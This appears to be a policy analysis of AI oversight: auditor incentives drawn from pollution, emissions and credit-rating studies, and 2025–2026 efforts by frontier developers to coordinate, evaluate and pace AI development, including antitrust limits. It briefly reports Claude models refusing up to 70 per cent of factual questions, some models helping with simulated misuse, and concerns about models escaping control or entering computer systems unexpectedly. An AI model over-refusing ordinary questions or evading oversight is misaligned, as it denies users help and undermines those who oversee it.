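Researchers have studied several industries in which a company chooses and pays its own inspector. The most useful study is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did.

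Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a different system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

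Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so hiring more honest people cannot explain the whole difference. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because most of them began together.

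Vehicle tests show how the number of inspectors can affect their leniency. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Because the state limited the price of a test, stations had little besides leniency to offer customers. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found that Californian drivers were about 30 per cent more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

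The New York results are correlations, and stations may open in areas where people drive newer, cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's age and type, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Credit rating agencies have much more of a reputation to protect than a garage. Bond issuers pay these agencies to judge the issuers' risk of default. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch gained more ground, the two older agencies gave ratings that were higher by a fraction of a notch on average (one step on the scale, such as from A to A+). Their ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default.

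The loss of accuracy matters more than the increase of less than one notch, because investors use ratings to tell borrowers apart. The mechanism may be the one Keeley proposed for banks, with an agency's reputation in place of a bank's licence.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

These studies suggest that a ban on paying for a particular result, as in Illinois, leaves most of the problem in place. The Gujarat factories did not need to make payment depend on a favourable result, because they could hire a different auditor the next year.

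A made-up example shows how large the incentive can be. An auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer. It expects to keep the client for five more years if it signs a clean report, but for only one if it reports serious failings. Honesty therefore costs it $8 million. If someone re-checks one audit in five and always spots a false report, the penalty has to exceed $40 million before honesty pays. In general, it must exceed

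*L*/*d*

where *L* is the income the auditor loses by being honest and *d* is the chance that somebody discovers a false report.

If the auditor's firm also earns $10 million a year from installing the developer's models and would lose that work too, honesty costs the firm $48 million and the penalty has to exceed $240 million. This is the main reason consultancies should not audit developers they are allied with. A separate audit department does not solve the problem if the partners share the profits.

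Losing a licence under the federal draft could be a large enough penalty in simple cases. An auditor with six such clients would lose about $60 million over five years. That is enough to keep it honest if it only sells audits, but not if it also has the consulting work.

Assigning auditors reduces *L* instead. If a regulator chooses the auditor for a fixed term at a fixed fee, the auditor loses nothing by reporting honestly, so even a modest penalty is enough to deter a dishonest report. Developers could still pay for the system through a levy.

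If the regulator assigns auditors, having more of them does not make it easier for a developer to shop for approval. Suppose each auditor has a 30 per cent chance of approving a doubtful developer, independently of the others. A developer that can quietly approach five auditors before hiring one has an 83 per cent chance of finding one that will approve. With two auditors, the chance is 51 per cent. If the regulator chooses the auditor, the chance is 30 per cent however many there are. Having several auditors is then an advantage, because they are less likely to share a blind spot or a faulty set-up, as the Irregular case showed for testers.

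Independent auditing is harder to arrange for AI than for factory pollution. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so an auditor that offends one loses a large part of its market. Few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to, so a rule that excluded everyone with commercial ties might leave a regulator with hardly anyone to assign. Developers will also object to showing their most valuable secrets to a randomly chosen auditor, though a regulator could let them reject one for a documented security reason.

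Re-checking an audit requires something to measure. A second auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, waited for the results and kept its safeguards switched on, and can repeat a sample of the tests. No instrument measures how likely a model is to escape human control, so nobody could pay auditors based on how accurately they judge that risk. The Gujarat reforms are therefore a better guide to auditing a developer's promises than to deciding whether its models are safe.

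Accurate reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. In Gujarat, the reports went to a regulator that could fine or close plants, and the plants with the worst readings cut pollution the most. Under the Accord, reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

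## Attempts by rival developers to coordinate on safety

An auditor can check whether one developer keeps its promises, but its rivals may have promised less. So since 2023, frontier developers have also tried to reach agreements with one another. The least demanding agreements involve sharing warnings about threats. The most demanding would limit how fast everyone develops new models, and nobody has signed one.

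### Sharing warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws that an attacker could exploit, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers were not members.

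Developers give up little by agreeing to warn each other about tricks that defeat their models' safeguards. A trick that works on one model often works on others, so a company that reports one can expect useful warnings in return. Companies have more reason to withhold information that would embarrass them or reveal how advanced their unreleased models are.

Members share this information in confidence, so outsiders can't check how much they pass on or whether a warning has ever changed a release. The Forum exists for problems like the faulty cybersecurity tests of 2026, when four of its members (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) had the same fault. Any warnings they gave one another about it were private.

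### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and in August both published the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some of its external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Each company found faults in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack, while o3 did about as well as the Claude models or better. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

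A rival developer has the skill to test a frontier model and, unlike a paid auditor, does not lose a client by reporting a fault. But it has a commercial reason to exaggerate the faults it finds. If two rivals publish tests of each other's models, each can respond to an unfair report with one of its own, although they could also tacitly agree to understate each other's faults.

The exercise could not delay a release, because all six models were already on sale. Neither company had promised to fix what the other found, and no third developer took part. The exercise also depended on goodwill between the two companies, which was scarce. Wired reported in early August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

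### Common promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

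The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, but anyone can easily see whether a company has published a framework. SaferAI found 12 frameworks to score in 2025, and Mistral still had none in June 2026.

The promise not to build a model that is too dangerous is much harder to check. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its model has reached it, so it can always keep the promise by moving the threshold. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul, but Anthropic faced no penalty.

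American companies had made similar promises to the Biden administration. Apple became the 16th company to do so in July 2024 (White House, 2024). Wang and colleagues later found public evidence for only about half of what the signatories had promised. Shared promises like these seem to have made safety frameworks normal among Western developers, with help from the laws that followed, but they have not stopped any company from doing what it wanted.

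### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of rival developers asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They argued that AI might soon do most AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

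The signatories did not ask for a slowdown, only for the ability to arrange one. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 of them a day after publication. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. OpenAI also responded as a company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes it as believing that the world may at some point need to pace AI. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

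The signatories had different views on what to do. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes several comments they published alongside the statement. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing them without waiting for the government.

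Schulman also hoped the statement would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That could help if developers are in a stag hunt, where each would prefer to slow down if it expected the others to, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing ahead whatever the others do. Employees don't control what their companies do, and a company can support having the option to slow down without agreeing that it is time to do so.

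### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei went further and argued that developers should slow down now. He used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so, not that training halts. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps:

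- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The first step is meant to make the other two possible, because developers can't rely on a speed limit without knowing whether their rivals obey it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

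Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to do the same. He also welcomed federal safety standards but thought companies need not wait for them, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model and implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

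Elon Musk endorsed the essay but seems to have had something different in mind. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not address Amodei's main concern, that developers use each model internally to build the next one faster. It could also weaken trust between developers, since in Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing, a long gap between developing a capability and releasing it tempts a firm to cheat.

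The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, were not receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has done most of what it promised in the first step. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

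METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR may then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

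Anthropic's choice of partners is less reassuring. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture also sells Claude to its clients. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

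Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but it is in early talks with Hugging Face, whose buyer, Nvidia, owns shares in Anthropic.

OpenAI took a month longer, signing agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research and two organisations that study the inner workings of models, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. It also described them as a first phase, so access may still widen.

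METR now works with both leading developers, so it could help check a later agreement on the speed of AI development. However, a few researchers cannot watch everything at a company of thousands.

### The three-company talks and the Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been talking about safety for several weeks when Amodei's essay appeared. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, revealed the talks on 15 September but gave no details, NDTV Profit reports. The talks appear to be about cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Bloomberg report.

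A more concrete plan emerged later that month. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the three companies want to create their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They are the only companies that have led Epoch AI's index since 2023, so their standards could cover most of the frontier. Smaller developers would then have to decide whether to follow rules they had not helped write.

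The White House Accord of 29 September has more members but commits them to less than Amodei asked for. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, each company sets up internal controls, forms a team to monitor them, hires an outside auditor and has a board committee review the results.

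The Accord sets no limit on speed and no minimum level of safety for all models. Only five of the 11 developers in Epoch AI's August ranking signed it. Moonshot and Alibaba, which ranked third and fourth, did not sign, nor did Microsoft or Amazon, which also train their own models. Zuckerberg had been unenthusiastic about a joint slowdown but signed, perhaps because the Accord does not require one.

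### What they had carried out by December

By the beginning of December, developers had made progress on outside scrutiny but not on a common speed limit.

| Proposal or promise | First made public | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | 12 September | METR team at work since October |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | 12 September | Four agreements signed, with less access than Altman promised, according to Mowshowitz |
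| Standards body run by three developers | September | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Accord: internal team and outside auditor | 29 September | Due by 31 December |
| Accord: minimum standards and review by board committee | 29 September | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Common limit on speed | 12 September | No agreement |

The Accord's deadlines come from a 3 December meeting between its signatories and the government, according to Reuters. The companies also agreed to announce by the end of the year how they will monitor their models' alignment and keep the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Their board committees have a slightly looser deadline and "will aim" to meet by the end of January.

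Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes how the leaders of several developers again asked for limits on 30 November. Amodei set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In September he had hoped companies could agree on much of this voluntarily while laws caught up, but he now argued that only a law could bind everyone. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each developer proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control.

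Amodei suggests a rule that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days. An evaluator could check fairly easily whether a developer had followed such a rule by comparing the date a model finished training with the date researchers began using it.

How much a wait slows a developer depends on how long each generation of models takes. If a developer normally needs six months between models, a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce its speed by at most 25 to 33 per cent. The actual reduction would be smaller, because its researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

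Altman and Brockman's thresholds would take effect only at dangerous levels of capability, which is an advantage if the danger rises suddenly. But somebody would have to measure how far an AI surpasses people, and existing tests already measure the strongest models poorly. A developer would also have a reason to make its AI score badly.

### Developers outside the agreement

Any limit that binds only some developers gives the others a chance to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which gives a rough idea of how long catching up would take.

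If the leaders stop and a follower four months behind continues at an unchanged pace, it draws level in four months. If the leaders go at half speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the follower needs eight. In general, a follower that is *g* months behind catches up after

*g*/(1 − *f*)

months, where *f* is the leaders' new speed as a fraction of their old one.

Developers with a four-month lead can delay their work by four months in total before rivals catch up, whether they stop completely or slow down. At half speed, the lead would last eight months, but in that time they would make only the progress they normally make in four, so the delay would still be four months. Anthropic's six-week delay is well within this limit, but the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for exceeds it.

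Followers also learn from the leaders, which this calculation leaves out. They read the leaders' research, imitate their products and sometimes train on the output of their models, a practice known as distillation. If a share *c* of a follower's progress depends on the leaders' progress and slows down with it, the time to catch up is *g*/((1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)).

| Leaders' speed | Followers' pace unchanged | Half of followers' progress depends on leaders |
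|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half | 8 months | 16 months |
| Three quarters | 16 months | 32 months |

If half of the followers' progress depends on the leaders, the total delay available doubles to eight months. A one-year delay would require two thirds of their progress to depend on the leaders, and a two-year delay would require five sixths. Nobody has measured this share. It may also change during a slowdown, since a follower that can no longer copy might do more research of its own.

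The four-month lead is also uncertain. It is an average, and in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about five points behind the leading model, rather than the average eight. But Epoch AI compares released models, so the leaders' real lead is longer if they have much better models internally.

People who disagree about a slowdown often disagree about how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones. Trump argues that slowing down would let China get ahead, Infocom reports, while Alberto thinks Chinese developers are too far behind to threaten the American lead. Both could be right, since the Americans would still be ahead after a pause of a few weeks but might not be after a year.

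Amodei proposes lengthening the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports export controls on chips, better protection against theft and measures against distillation. In the example above, blocking all copying would halve the followers' speed. If the leaders also slowed to half speed, the gap would stop shrinking.

These measures could make an agreement with China harder to reach, because China sees them as an attempt to hold it back. Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by common tests before release. He considers a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would do little strategic harm to either side, though this depends on both sides slowing down.

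### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American competition law forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat a plain agreement between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. According to Infocom, lawyers have warned that an agreement between AI developers to slow down could count as a limit on output.

An agreement between rival developers to delay new AI models could cost their customers money. Suppose a company uses an AI model for a million tasks a month at $10 each, and the next generation of models would do the same work for $6 each. If all the leading developers agree to postpone that generation by six months, the company pays $24 million more. The developers also save on research and worry less about losing the company's business to one another, and a cartel might make the same agreement for those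 reasons alone.

Developers that coordinate for the sake of safety may still break antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court said, in effect, that only Congress can decide that competition is too dangerous for an industry. The argument that AI developers must slow down together because racing is unsafe looks similar to the one the court rejected.

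Gan notes that the law treats common standards more leniently. An agreement that every model must pass certain safety tests before release would probably be easier to defend than an agreement that nobody will release a model before June. Both could delay releases, but under the first, a developer could release sooner by getting better at safety.

Sharing information about threats carries even less legal risk. In a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said companies were unlikely to break competition law by properly exchanging technical details such as signs of an attack and ways to block it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests using the statement as a model for AI, but warns that it does not settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development, their output or the timing of releases. Companies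 that want to cooperate are advised to define the project narrowly, keep prices and business plans out of it, and make their own decisions afterwards.

This distinction explains why the developers seem to disagree about whether they need an exemption. Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need one for their talks, which he compared to airlines cooperating on safety. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Lehane can be right about the talks even if a slowdown would require an exemption.

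Current and former officials gave them little encouragement. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The department can also review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it, so developers could test the legal limits without a new law.

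Kanter's first point is true of ordinary faults, which a developer can fix without asking its rivals, but it is less convincing for dangers that grow with the speed of the whole industry. In Gan's model, one developer that nearly stopped its research achieved only 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to a "liability exemption" for the developers, arguing that they will be careful if they have to pay for the harm they cause. But a waiver that let rivals discuss safety would not by itself protect any of them from a lawsuit over an accident. Such a waiver is easy to confuse with a liability exemption, partly because OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm done by AI.

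Congress has considered only a small exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. By mid-September, congressional negotiators had added the proposal to the annual defence bill, according to a source quoted by NDTV Profit. The proposal had not become law by the end of November, when Ya Libnan found no new AI laws in the 11 weeks since Amodei's first essay.

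The exemption would give the Frontier Model Forum's members more legal certainty for the kind of sharing they already do, but it would not cover an agreement to slow down. The next Congress might be willing to go further, since Democrats won both chambers in November and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form any effort will take.

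### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

More broadly, Ferguson accused the leading developers of "asking for barriers to entry", which he called "moat digging". Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, similarly argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leaders keep their advantage by letting them write the rules for everyone else. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and other small technology companies share this concern.

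David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, gave the most specific version of this argument. He said audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that a big company can absorb but a small one can't. For example, a cost of $20 million a year would be 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but 10 per cent for a company with revenue of $200 million.

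Lawmakers can largely avoid this by exempting small companies. Illinois, for instance, requires audits only of frontier developers above a certain revenue. But a revenue-based exemption also leaves out small companies that can publish an open-weight model, which anyone can strip of its safeguards. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would apply to such a model and still exempt the many businesses that adapt weaker ones.

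A standards body run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deserves more suspicion because its members could choose tests that suit their own methods, or require security that only a very large company can afford. They might do so without noticing that it favors them. Giving seats to smaller developers and outside researchers would reduce this danger, and so would a rule allowing anyone who meets the standard to say so.

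Limits on speed affect competition differently. If only the leaders slow down, they lose their advantage, as the earlier calculation shows, so an agreement between them would be a poor way to protect their lead. But if all developers go at half speed, a follower four months behind needs eight months to reach the leaders' present level. The leaders' advantage in capability stays the same but lasts twice as long.

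A limit that applied only above a certain capability level would avoid this. Followers could go at full speed until they reached that level, while the leaders waited there for safety research to catch up. Altman and Brockman's thresholds could work this way. Because the leaders would lose their head start, it would be harder to accuse them of protecting themselves, but they and their investors would also have a reason to resist the limit once it started to constrain them.
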